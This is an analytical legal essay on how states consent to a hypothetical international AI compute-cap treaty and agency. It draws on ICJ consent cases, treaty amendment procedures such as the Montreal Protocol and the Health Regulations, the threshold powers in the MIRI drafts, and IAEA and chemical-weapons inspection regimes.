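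### Rwanda and the case it came to contest

In 2002 the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda at the ICJ over the war in eastern Congo. The Court can decide a case only if both states have consented, and Rwanda's reservation to the Genocide Convention was an obstacle. Congo therefore argued, among other things, that Rwanda had accepted jurisdiction by taking part in the case. Rwanda had followed every procedural step, filed its arguments and sent its lawyers. Rwanda replied that it had come only to contest jurisdiction. If that counted as consent, a state could safely avoid the Court's jurisdiction only by staying out of the proceedings.

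In *Armed Activities* (2006), the ICJ held that Rwanda had not consented to its jurisdiction by taking part in the proceedings. Consent to jurisdiction needs no particular form, and a state can give it through separate acts. But the state's conduct must be "an unequivocal indication" that it accepts jurisdiction in a "voluntary and indisputable" manner. Rwanda had objected to jurisdiction at every stage and took part in order to object.

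The test is strict, but a state can meet it without a formal declaration. The Court took the wording from the *Corfu Channel* case, which Britain brought against Albania in 1947 after mines damaged two British warships. Albania wrote to the Court that Britain had no right to bring the case on its own, but that Albania was prepared to appear anyway, and the judges treated the letter as consent. An agency with power to inspect or stop training runs would have authority over states much as a court does, so a judge would probably require conduct as clear as Albania's letter.

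Congo also relied on a March 2005 speech in which Rwanda's justice minister told the UN Commission on Human Rights that "past reservations not yet withdrawn will shortly be withdrawn". Rwanda argued that a justice minister could not bind the state in this way. The Court disagreed, saying that ministers other than the foreign minister may sometimes bind their state in their own field. But such a statement creates an obligation only if it is clear and specific, and the minister had not mentioned the Genocide Convention or given a date. Technology ministers speak in similarly general terms at AI summits. If one of them promised specific limits on specific data centres, the promise might well bind the state.

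Rwanda issued a decree in 1995 that withdrew all its reservations to treaties. The decree had no effect internationally, because Rwanda never notified the other parties to the convention. Likewise, a state would not become a party to an AI treaty by writing the treaty's cap into its own law.

Congo's allegations included genocide, but their seriousness made no difference to whether the Court could hear them. IDSA's *Between Justice and Jurisdiction*, a commentary from an Indian defence think tank, points out that even grave allegations do not automatically create jurisdiction. Supporters who expect catastrophe without an AI agency can offer states a strong reason to join, but the danger alone would not give the agency authority over a state that had not consented.

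### The argument from participation

No AI governance author appears to have argued that a state could become subject to an agency by taking part in its work. The proposals rely on treaties or openly non-binding commitments. Miotti and Wasil's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), has conventional final clauses, under which signatories must ratify, accept or approve it and other states can accede. The review by Scholefield and colleagues describes developers who voluntarily report to government AI safety institutes, but recommends a treaty for obligations between states.

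*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a law text, classes the declarations from the AI summits as soft law, meaning commitments without binding force. These include the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which more than eighty states and organisations endorsed, including the United States and China. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Russia, Iran and others strongly opposed UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics because they wanted to protect state sovereignty. Governments that bargain this hard even over non-binding texts are unlikely to agree that attending a meeting could bind them.

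The argument is still worth explaining because it would be tempting to use against a state that cooperated with an agency for years and then stopped.

1. *A state can consent by its conduct, without a formal act.* The ICJ accepted this for its own jurisdiction, and Article 11 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states agree on any means of consent. But they have to agree on it, and a treaty that calls for ratification or accession has chosen other means. Under the Vienna Convention, a non-party must also accept a treaty duty in writing.

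2. *Taking part in a regime is conduct that expresses consent to its authority.* It may express something else entirely. A government might attend meetings to learn what its rivals are planning, to argue for weaker rules, or, like Rwanda in court, to object. Conduct with several reasonable explanations is not unequivocal.

3. *A state that takes the benefits of a regime should carry its burdens.* This is the most appealing premise, and the judges in the temple case partly relied on Thailand's fifty years of benefits. However, Thailand was a party to the treaty that provided them. A non-party has no right to an AI treaty's benefits. Whatever it receives comes from a government or company that chose to provide it, and could have asked for a written promise in return.

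4. *Other states rely on its participation and would lose if it stopped.* They might. A government could hold back its own training runs because a powerful neighbour seemed to be cooperating. But estoppel requires a clear and consistent position to rely on, and the official who holds the treaty documents, in Miotti and Wasil's draft the UN Secretary-General, can tell anyone which states have ratified. A government that could have checked will find it hard to show that it was misled.

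5. *So the state has accepted the authority of the agency.* Even if everything before this were true, the conclusion would be too broad. A state that has declared its chips every year may have accepted a duty to declare chips. It has not thereby agreed to licences or stop orders, just as West Germany's claims to its seabed did not commit it to a method of dividing it.

Another practical objection, which Rwanda made in its own defence, is that cautious governments would stay away if taking part could bind them. That would be a problem for an AI agency, because several of the proposals rely on trials and voluntary steps, which governments are more likely to take if they can stop.

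### A state that never ratifies

In a hypothetical case, a state called Merovia has several large data centres but makes no AI chips. An AI treaty in force bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and lets an agency inspect data centres. Its final clauses match those in Miotti and Wasil's draft, so it binds only states that ratify or accede.

Merovia signs the treaty in 2028 but does not ratify it. It is not bound by the ban or by the duty to admit inspectors, and has only a signatory's limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Its technology minister then tells a summit that Merovia will ratify "soon". This does not change Merovia's obligations, because the minister has not promised any particular act by any particular date. West Germany had also announced that it intended to ratify the Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf, and the International Court of Justice held that it was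 not bound.

For the next two years Merovian diplomats attend the agency's meetings as observers. Merovia is still not bound by the treaty, though its diplomats must follow the rules of the meetings and keep any promise of confidentiality they have made. The risk comes from claims that Merovia leaves unanswered. Suppose the agency's annual report lists it among the "states that accept inspection" and the agency sends a copy to Merovia's foreign ministry. A claim that specific calls for a reply, much as the French map did. One year of silence would probably do no harm, because the record of ratifications contradicts the report, but twenty years of silence might. Merovia can remove the risk by rejecting the claim in a two-line letter.

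In 2030 Merovia invites the inspectors to one data centre for three days. It is bound by the terms of that visit. If it promised in an exchange of letters to give the inspectors immunity and show them its register of chips, it must do so, because such letters can form a separate agreement. But it has not accepted the treaty's article on inspections.

The following year the agency asks to come back. Merovia may refuse without giving a reason, even though it let the agency in before. The ICJ (2018) rejected a similar argument from past conduct when Bolivia tried to make Chile negotiate over access to the Pacific, which Bolivia had lost in a nineteenth-century war. Chile had shown several times over many decades that it was willing to negotiate, but the court held that this did not create a duty to do so. There was no acquiescence, because Bolivia could not point to a declaration that had required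 a response from Chile, and no estoppel, because Bolivia had not relied on Chile's conduct to its detriment. Bolivia also argued that it had a legitimate expectation of further talks. The court found no general principle of international law protecting such expectations, although tribunals have referred to them in disputes between foreign investors and states.

Merovia could probably have ended the first visit early, unless its letters ruled that out. In Congo's case against Uganda, the ICJ held in 2005 that Congo had needed no particular formalities to withdraw its consent to the presence of Ugandan troops. The agency would have a better claim to a second visit if Merovia had promised annual visits in its letters. It might also have one if Merovia had admitted inspectors every year for a long time, had not objected when the agency described this as a duty, and had led other states to give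 up some safeguard. Even then, the duty would probably cover only the site the inspectors had been visiting.

Merovia then buys 20,000 AI chips from companies in states that are parties to the treaty. It has to keep to the contracts and any conditions in the export licences, but buying chips does not make it a party. If the sellers' governments had demanded inspections in return and Merovia had agreed in writing, it would have to allow them because of that agreement, even though it had never ratified the treaty.

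The chip sales give the parties their best argument for estoppel, because they cannot easily get the chips back. They would still need to show that they had relied on a clear statement by Merovia. If its president had publicly promised not to use the chips for runs above the treaty's limit, the promise might bind Merovia even if no one had relied on it. In 1974 the ICJ held France to public statements by its president and ministers that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. If the promise did bind Merovia, it would have to respect the limit on those chips, but the agency would gain no right to inspect them.

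Suppose there was no such promise, and in 2033 Merovia starts a run of 10^25 FLOP and refuses to admit inspectors. The agency's lawyers might argue that the signature, the meetings, the visit and the purchases add up to consent even if none of them is enough alone. Bolivia also made this kind of argument, and the ICJ rejected it, finding that grounds which had each failed to create an obligation did not create one together.

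A more recent case is slightly more favorable to the agency. Gabon relied on copies of a document known as the Bata Convention, which it said had settled its frontiers with Equatorial Guinea in 1974. The ICJ (2025) accepted that several indications pointing the same way can be more decisive than any one of them. But the two countries had never applied the document and had gone on negotiating for decades, and the ICJ found by fourteen votes to one that it was not a treaty with the force of law. Merovia's conduct is also mixed, because it could have ratified for five years and did not.

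Merovia is therefore not bound by the ban, and its run probably does not breach its duty as a signatory either. The parties can refuse to sell it more chips and stop inviting its diplomats. The agency has no authority to order Merovia to stop the run.

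## Rules that change after a state has joined

Merovia could ignore the ban because it never ratified the treaty. States that do ratify may have to obey a different limit a few years later from the one they accepted, because an AI agency has to be able to change its thresholds as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to train an equally capable model. At that rate, a cap still set at 10^24 FLOP after three years would allow models as capable as those that take about 2.7×10^25 FLOP to train today, slightly more than Belfield's figure for GPT-4.

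Ratifying every change would take too long, so many treaties have states consent in advance to a procedure for making later rules. These procedures differ mainly in how easily a state can avoid being bound by a new rule it opposes.

### Methods that leave each state a choice

Ordinary amendment protects a state's consent best, but it is usually very slow. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, every party may take part in negotiating an amendment, and the amendment does not bind a party that does not accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. An amendment to the NPT needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five recognised nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board. Scher and colleagues note that the parties have never amended the treaty and have adapted it through review conferences instead.

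Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) proposes a framework convention on AI followed by protocols, so that obligations can grow as states agree on more. Each protocol would be a separate treaty, and no state would be bound by a text it had not seen. This approach might work well for incident reporting, but it would be a poor way to manage a cap that may have to fall every year.

The Chicago Convention of 1944, which governs civil aviation, allows rules to change faster. The 36-member council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote. Under Article 38, a state that cannot or will not follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO informs the other members. If the standard is an amended one, the state has sixty days to give notice. The state may then lawfully keep its own rule, except over the high seas,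 where ICAO's rules of the air apply to everyone.

Völkerrechtsblog credits this arrangement with near-universal adoption of the standards and a "compliance culture sustained by peer visibility". That is a little generous, since ICAO's audits have found many states that neither comply nor notify. States also have a reason not to deviate, because other countries need not recognise aircraft certified to a lower standard.

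A state that notified a difference from a compute cap would be announcing that it intended to train larger models than its rivals. The rivals could refuse to sell it chips, but this would matter less if it made its own. They might well notify differences of their own. Article 38 would suit less sensitive rules, such as the format in which states register their chips.

### Silence as acceptance

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea covers matters such as hulls, lifeboats and radio. Under its 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it, and governments were too slow to do so. The 1974 version made silence count as acceptance for most technical rules. Once two-thirds of the parties voting have adopted an amendment, it is considered accepted after a set period, normally two years and never less than one, unless enough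 parties object. Six months later it enters into force for every party that did not object in time.

Tacit acceptance can take states a long way from the original text of a treaty. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used it to adopt a security code for ships and ports, which they agreed on in December 2002 and which took effect in July 2004. States that had joined a convention on safety at sea now had to make sure that their ports had security officers and plans.

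An amendment fails for everyone if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties' merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's tonnage. An AI treaty could count computing power instead of tonnage. But by most estimates the United States hosts well over half of the world's AI computing power, so it could then block any amendment alone.

### The 2024 Health Regulations

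The International Health Regulations require states to detect and report disease outbreaks. They rest on an unusual power in the WHO's constitution, which lets the World Health Assembly, where all members vote, adopt binding regulations on a short list of subjects. Under Article 22, as a European Union decision restates it, amendments enter into force for all members except those that notify a rejection or reservation in time. An amendment takes effect for the others no matter how many states reject it.

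The latest amendments to the International Health Regulations began with proposals from the United States in January 2022. That May, the World Health Assembly could agree only on shorter deadlines for future changes. Amendments would take effect after 12 months instead of 24, and states would have 10 months to reject them instead of 18. More than 300 further proposals followed, and on 1 June 2024 the assembly adopted a much larger set by consensus. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, call the 2024 amendments the most significant reform since the assembly adopted the current Regulations after the SARS outbreak. They created the category of "pandemic emergency" and established equity and solidarity as principles for interpreting the Regulations.

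According to a government statement to the UK Parliament, the WHO's Director-General notified states of the amendments on 19 September 2024, and states had until 19 July 2025 to reject them or enter reservations. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, stressed that the amendments gave the WHO no new powers.

The United States announced on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, that it was rejecting the amendments. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. complained of "vague and broad" terminology, as New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* reported, and said the changes could interfere with the country's sovereign right to make health policy. The WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the amendments were clear about sovereignty and that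 the WHO could not order lockdowns.

Observador's *Estados Unidos rejeitam alterações adotadas pela OMS para combater pandemias* (2025) reports that the United States had already announced that it was leaving the WHO, but had to reject the amendments separately because the State Department held that they would bind it anyway. The previous administration had taken part in the negotiations and welcomed the result. An opt-out period in an AI treaty would likewise give a new government a chance to refuse what its predecessor agreed to, provided it takes office before the period ends.

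Most of the other rejections had more to do with timing. The Otago Daily Times' *Baffling back-out* reports that five states rejected the amendments outright (the United States, Italy, Israel, Argentina and New Zealand) and seven said they needed more time. Germany could not be bound until its parliament had passed a law, as the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations* explains, so it rejected the amendments first and accepted them later.

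New Zealand had also rejected the shorter 2022 deadlines, so it kept the old 18-month limit, which ran until March 2026. McLennan (2026), in *NZ’s rejection of new WHO pandemic rules makes 'no real sense'*, reports that two ministers made the decision without seeking cabinet approval and gave different reasons for it. The health minister said domestic procedures were unfinished, although the government had about two years to review the text.

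By early 2026 the amendments were in force for 184 of the 197 parties, according to a WHO presentation. Nine parties were still under the 2022 version and four under an older one. This is an impressive way of getting states to join. The Council of Europe's AI convention attracted one ratification in two years, and the WHO's separate Pandemic Agreement, which the assembly adopted in May 2025, needs 60 ratifications before it takes effect. But the 184 include every government that did nothing, so the figure is weak evidence of support.

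Three versions of the Health Regulations can exist side by side because even the oldest requires states to report outbreaks. An opt-out from a compute cap would do much more damage. If the agency cut the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP and the United States opted out, American companies could legally train models with ten times as much compute as anyone else. China would probably not accept the cut before it knew what the United States would do, and both might wait until the last day and then reject it. The treaty could let a cut take effect only if neither country opts out, but that would give each a veto.

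### Adjustments that bind every party

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, allows no opt-out from some changes. Under Article 2(9), the parties may tighten the limits on chemicals that the protocol already controls. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The new limits then bind every party, including those that voted against them.

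In practice, the parties have used this power by consensus, without a vote. The original text would have halved consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. To control a new chemical, however, the parties need an ordinary amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Domestic courts may also decline to treat the parties' decisions as domestic law, as an American court did in 2006 with another kind of decision.

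The delay before a change takes effect matters a great deal when algorithms improve quickly. The last column below shows the effect of the threefold yearly fall over each delay.

| Method | Who can stop the change for everyone | Usual minimum delay | Compute then needed for the same capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment (Vienna Convention) | Nobody, but it binds only states that accept it | None fixed; often years | Depends on ratification |
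| Notified differences (Chicago Convention) | A majority of all members | About 3 months | 76% |
| Tacit acceptance (ship safety) | More than a third of parties, or half the world's tonnage | 18 months | 19% |
| Opt-out (Health Regulations) | Nobody, once the assembly has adopted it | 12 months | 33% |
| Majority adjustment (Montreal Protocol) | A third of those voting, or half of either group | 6 months | 58% |

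These delays begin only once states have adopted the change or received formal notice of it, so the time spent negotiating is extra. Even the Montreal Protocol's six-month delay would be uncomfortably long if a new training method suddenly made small runs dangerous, which is why MIRI's drafters wanted something quicker.

### Thirty days under the MIRI drafts

In both MIRI drafts, the Director-General may change a compute threshold immediately "where inaction poses a security risk". The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The same power covers the size at which states must declare a chip cluster and the boundaries of restricted research.

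Suppose Norway has joined but has no council seat. A Norwegian company is training a model on 100 H100s with the agency's approval. The run will use 5×10^23 FLOP, about two months of computing at full speed. It has reached 2×10^23 when the Director-General cuts the cap from 10^24 to 10^23.

The new cap binds Norway from day 1. The company's run is already at twice the limit, and a party that discovers a run above a threshold must report and halt it, so Norway must order the company to stop. Neither draft has a transitional rule for runs that were lawful when they began.

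*Days 2 to 30.* Under the September draft, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 15 council members first seek consensus. If they have not reached it after 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. The quorum is ten, so six votes can be enough, or fewer if some members abstain. The United States and China have no veto, so the council could approve the cut even if both voted against it. Norway has no vote on the council, but it can lobby the members and votes in the conference that elects ten of them.

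Under the November draft, either the United States or China can veto the cut, so it might end by day 2. Norway has no vote at any stage.

On day 31, under the September draft, the cut stays in force if the council has approved it, and the cap returns to 10^24 if the council never voted. The draft is unclear on whether a cut that the council votes down on day 10 ends then or runs for its full 30 days. Under the November draft, the cut survives only if both the United States and China approve it, so inaction by either one ends it. Under both drafts, the Norwegian company may still have to wait, because a run that a state has halted for exceeding a threshold can resume only with the agency's approval.

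Neither draft prevents the Director-General from issuing the same cut again on day 31. Under the November draft, the United States or China could veto it again. Under the September draft, a majority of the council could refuse every month to extend the cut and still face a new one, unless two-thirds of the members were willing to dismiss the Director-General. The drafters could solve this by adding a sentence that forbids a repeat without the council's approval.

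The November draft gives the United States and China as much control over lasting changes as they would have under ordinary amendment. It gives Norway less control than any party to the Montreal Protocol has, since those parties can at least vote. The September draft treats the two powers more like other states, and it seems very unlikely that either government would accept a cap that six other states could lower.

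Changes to the main text follow different rules. Under the September draft, an amendment needs the acceptance of every party, but one recommended by the council passes by tacit acceptance unless any party rejects it within 90 days. Norway alone could therefore block a change to the withdrawal clause, but it would have no vote on a tenfold cut in the cap.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar 90-day rule for technical changes, but an objection only sends the proposal to the conference of all parties, which can still adopt it. Under the November draft, amendments take effect when the council reaches consensus. The council must circulate them to the other parties with an explanation, but those parties can only comment.

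### When the agency does not answer

Under tacit acceptance, a state that does not object to a rule change in time is bound by it. The September draft also treats the agency's silence as consent, so if a party reports a run in the supervised band and the agency has not responded after 30 days, the run counts as approved.

The rule protects companies if the agency loses their paperwork, but it does little to stop the agency from delaying them deliberately. The agency can extend the period any number of times by giving notice that it needs more time, and a one-line notice on day 29 is enough. A party can appeal against excessive delay to the council or to the Director-General, who runs the body responsible for the delay. The rule would be stronger if it allowed only one extension and approval followed automatically when that extension expired.

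The rule that treats the agency's silence as approval could also conflict with the power to change thresholds. Suppose a party reports a run of 5×10^23 FLOP on day 1, the Director-General lowers the cap to 10^23 on day 20, and the agency has not replied by day 31. The better reading is that the run is not approved, because it is now illegal and the rule covers only runs between the two thresholds. But if the cut lapses on day 50, it is unclear whether the company already has approval or must start again, and the draft should settle this.

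The November draft requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before a training run can start, so their silence does not count as consent.

### Consent to a rule that does not yet exist

A government that ratified either draft in 2027 would be agreeing to whatever cap the council might set in 2035. Legally, consent to the procedure is enough. Article 48 of the Vienna Convention lets a state escape a treaty because of an error only if the error concerns a fact or situation that the state assumed to exist when the treaty was concluded. A wrong prediction about how far the council would go does not qualify.

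It is still fair to ask how much a government has agreed to when the rules can change after it joins. The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for advance consent. Its 1987 preamble already named the elimination of ozone-depleting substances as the ultimate objective, so a state that joined in 1988 knew the goal and the list of chemicals, though not the dates. Compute thresholds are similar, because anyone who reads the MIRI drafts can see that the caps will probably fall as algorithms improve.

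The power over research is harder to defend on this ground. The same 30-day clause lets the Director-General widen the scope of restricted research immediately, and no parliament could know in 2027 which branches of computer science that might reach. A treaty could sensibly keep the emergency power for thresholds but require a slower procedure, in which every party has a vote, before the agency restricts a new field.

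Defenders of advance consent can also argue that a state which stays in a treaty after a change has accepted it. The strength of this argument depends on how easily the state can leave. The IAEA's statute lets a member withdraw whenever it is unwilling to accept an amendment. Under both MIRI drafts, a state may leave only because of extraordinary events, on 12 months' notice, and must first give up its covered chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, other states may still use sabotage or military force against it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. The drafters chose these terms because they fear that one departure could restart the race. But a state may remain under them only because the consequences of leaving are too severe, so its continued membership is weak evidence that it agrees with the latest cap.

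If exit is to be that difficult, states need more protection inside the treaty. One option is to adapt the double majority of the Montreal Protocol, so that a lasting cut needs a majority of the states with large data centres and a majority of the rest. Norway would then have a vote, and states without chips could not impose a cut on those that have them. The treaty could also limit the Director-General's emergency power, for instance by forbidding cuts of more than a factor of ten or caps below 10^22 FLOP. Legislators voting on ratification would then know the lowest possible cap for 2035, though not the cap itself.

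## Consent to inspections

If Norway ratified an AI treaty, it would have to obey every new cap that the agency lawfully adopted. Whether inspectors could enter a Norwegian data centre to check would depend on what else Norway had agreed to. Under nuclear law, a state consents to inspections in several steps and can stop at any of them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state consents to nearly everything when it ratifies. An AI treaty could follow either pattern, and the choice would largely determine how easily a government could keep inspectors away from a site it had not declared.

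### Joining without opening the door

A state joins the IAEA by accepting its statute after the existing members approve its application. It pays contributions, votes in the General Conference and can ask for technical help, but membership does not oblige it to open its reactors to inspectors. India and Israel have been members since 1957, and both keep the plants behind their weapons programmes closed to inspectors.

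A state can also admit inspectors without joining the agency that sends them. The IAEA's safeguards, meaning its inspections and related checks, rest on separate agreements with each country. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states had such agreements in force in June 2025. That September, the IAEA (2025) listed 180 members, with one more state about to join. So at least ten states accept inspections by an organisation in which they have no vote. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Membership, Safeguards Agreements, and Additional Protocols* (2021) shows Andorra as one of them.

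The NPT has 191 parties if one counts North Korea. Article III requires parties without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, but each must still negotiate an agreement with the IAEA. That agreement should be in force within eighteen months of the start of negotiations. Somalia ratified the NPT in 1970, and its safeguards agreement took effect in 2026, as did Guinea's, according to a statement by the EU (2026) to the IAEA's board. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* listed Somalia, Guinea, Equatorial Guinea and South Sudan as the last countries without an agreement at the end of 2024. South Sudan is not a party to the NPT, so Equatorial Guinea now seems to be the only party still late.

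The delay did little harm in Somalia, which has hardly any nuclear material. But North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. In the meantime, it started up the reactor that later supplied plutonium for its bombs. An AI treaty that left inspections to a later agreement would give a state with large data centres the same opportunity.

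The NPT does not require the five states it recognises as nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. Each has made a voluntary offer that lets the IAEA inspect selected civilian sites, according to the Arms Control Association. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, have agreements that cover only the items listed in them, according to the IAEA. Nuclear law therefore requires least of the United States and China, whose data centres an AI agency would most need to enter.

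### Declared sites and undeclared ones

A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material. The state declares what it has and where, and inspectors check the declaration with measurements, cameras and seals. About 185 states now have a comprehensive agreement, based on the IAEA's total of 191, minus the eight states with special arrangements, plus Guinea and Somalia.

The IAEA's access is weakest at buildings that a state has not declared. It can ask for a "special inspection" there, but it normally needs the state's agreement to enter. A refusal goes to the IAEA's board, and this has led to disputes over undeclared material. Some states have accepted even less inspection. The IAEA used to offer countries with very little nuclear material a Small Quantities Protocol, which suspended both their duty to make a first report and the inspectors' right to verify. Thirteen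 states still had the old version in June 2025. The IAEA now draws no conclusion about them, although each has a comprehensive agreement in force.

The IAEA's board approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997 to address undeclared nuclear activity, after inspectors had missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. A state that accepts it reports on more of its nuclear industry, including the manufacture and export of sensitive technology (NTI, 2021). Inspectors can visit places outside the declared plants at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. This access is narrower than the "anytime, anywhere" access that popular accounts sometimes describe, because the IAEA must give its reasons in writing and the state may protect commercial secrets or offer another way of answering the IAEA's question.

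States are free to decline the protocol. The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026) counted 140 states with both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol in force in June 2026, which leaves about 45 with only the comprehensive agreement. Japan's diplomat told the board that without the protocol the IAEA cannot give credible assurance that a country has no undeclared nuclear material. For 31 of the states without it in 2024, the IAEA could conclude only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful use. An AI agency with similarly limited powers could report that declared chips were being used as agreed, but it could not credibly rule out undeclared ones.

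### Approving the inspectors

A state that has agreed to inspections still has a say in who carries them out. Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA's Director General proposes each inspector by name, and the state has 30 days to accept or object. If a state's repeated objections obstruct inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the board. Under the Additional Protocol, by contrast, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months.

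A state can also withdraw its approval of an inspector later. In September 2023 Iran withdrew approval for several inspectors, about a third of the IAEA's most experienced group there. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, condemned the decision but conceded that Iran's agreement formally allowed it.

A state's power to veto individual inspectors would be a bigger problem for an AI agency than for nuclear or chemical inspectorates, because the AI agency would have fewer qualified people to choose from. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers at frontier AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. China would also have reason to suspect an American inspector who had worked for one of those companies, and the United States would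 have reason to suspect a Chinese inspector with a similar background. The treaty could limit each state to a fixed number of objections and bar it from objecting once it has been notified of an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention already contains the second rule.

| Step | States | What the state accepts | What it can still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA membership | 180 (September 2025) | Contributions and the statute | Any inspection of its own programme |
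| NPT | 191, counting North Korea | For states without nuclear weapons, a duty to negotiate safeguards | Entry, until the safeguards agreement is in force |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | About 185 | Inspections of declared material | Most visits to undeclared places, unless the board insists |
| Additional Protocol | 140 with a comprehensive agreement | More reporting, and short-notice visits beyond declared plants | Some rooms or documents, if it offers another way to answer |
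| Approval of inspectors | Each state under inspection | Named individuals | Any one of them |

Iran has shown that a state can keep inspectors out even while its consent is in force. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement dates from 1974. The IAEA stopped its checks there when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation, as the IAEA (2025) reported. A year later Iran maintained that the attacks had made normal safeguards legally untenable, according to the IAEA (2026). The EU replied that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances. That is the better reading of the law, but inspectors have not returned to all the sites. In October a member of parliament said that leaving the NPT was on the agenda, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*

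Iran's complaint would occur to other governments too, because a register of declared sites could also be used as a list of targets, and the MIRI drafts combine such a register with a right to use force. Cautious governments would probably want a promise that nobody will attack a site under inspection.

### Saudi Arabia stops one step short

Saudi Arabia joined the NPT in 1988, and its comprehensive agreement took effect in 2009, but with the old Small Quantities Protocol. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) reports that the kingdom was slow to change this despite repeated requests. The IAEA (2025) told a UN conference that the old protocol ended on 31 December 2024. By then the subject had become more pressing. Saudi Arabia has a finished research reactor, not yet fuelled, and its energy minister had announced plans for the "entire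 nuclear fuel cycle". Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible.

On 22 July 2026, Trump announced a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia. It would let the kingdom enrich uranium, a process that can also produce bomb material, and does not require the Additional Protocol. *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the administration had already sent Congress a report on waiving the protocol requirement and promised a separate "Bilateral Safeguards Agreement" with extra checks. In September, Grossi called the protocol the "ideal setup" but said that the IAEA would have very similar powers over the sensitive activities (Murphy, 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*).

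The Saudi agreement gives inspectors extra powers in fewer places than the Additional Protocol does. The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog chief*, which carries a Reuters account of the text sent to the IAEA's board on 18 November, reports that Saudi Arabia may enrich or reprocess nuclear material only at a "covered site". It must give inspectors access to any place on such a site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. These are the Additional Protocol's notice periods, but the agreement omits the protocol's right to visit undeclared locations. A hidden enrichment plant would break the agreement, but the IAEA would still have to ask for a special inspection to look for it.

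Diplomats told Reuters that the board approved the text that day. US lawmakers had yet to approve the wider deal. Grossi called the outcome "very satisfactory", but he is also a candidate for UN Secretary-General and needs the United States at least not to oppose him, so his praise deserves somewhat less weight.

Grossi said that Saudi Arabia had agreed to additional measures "on a voluntary basis", according to Gulf News' *US Saudi nuclear agreement 'satisfactory': IAEA*. If Saudi Arabia chose to sign up to more than the NPT requires, that promise binds it like any other. But if "voluntary" means that it may stop when it likes, the IAEA could lose the extra checks, as it did in Iran, which signed an Additional Protocol in 2003, never ratified it, and twice applied it for a few years and then stopped.

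An AI agency could copy the clause in the IAEA's statute that lets it apply safeguards whenever the parties to a bilateral deal ask it to. Because of this clause, the United States and Saudi Arabia did not need to create a new body for their arrangement. With a similar clause in its founding treaty, an AI agency could inspect under a deal between the United States and China even if neither had accepted its other powers. Chip exporters could also demand inspections as a condition of sale. Saudi Arabia was in a strong position to resist such demands because it had invited Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its reactors. A country buying advanced AI chips would have less leverage because there are far fewer sellers.

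### Consent on ratification

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 parties. Under Article IX, any party may request a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" on another party's territory, whether or not that party has declared it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, gives the accused state at least twelve hours' notice before the inspectors land.

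A state accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention has no right to refuse an inspection, because it agreed to such inspections when it ratified the convention. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop one only if three-quarters of its members vote within twelve hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

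A 1998 US law lets the president deny a challenge inspection that may threaten national security, although the Chemical Weapons Convention contains no such exception. Refusing an inspection on that ground would therefore be legal under US law but would breach the convention.

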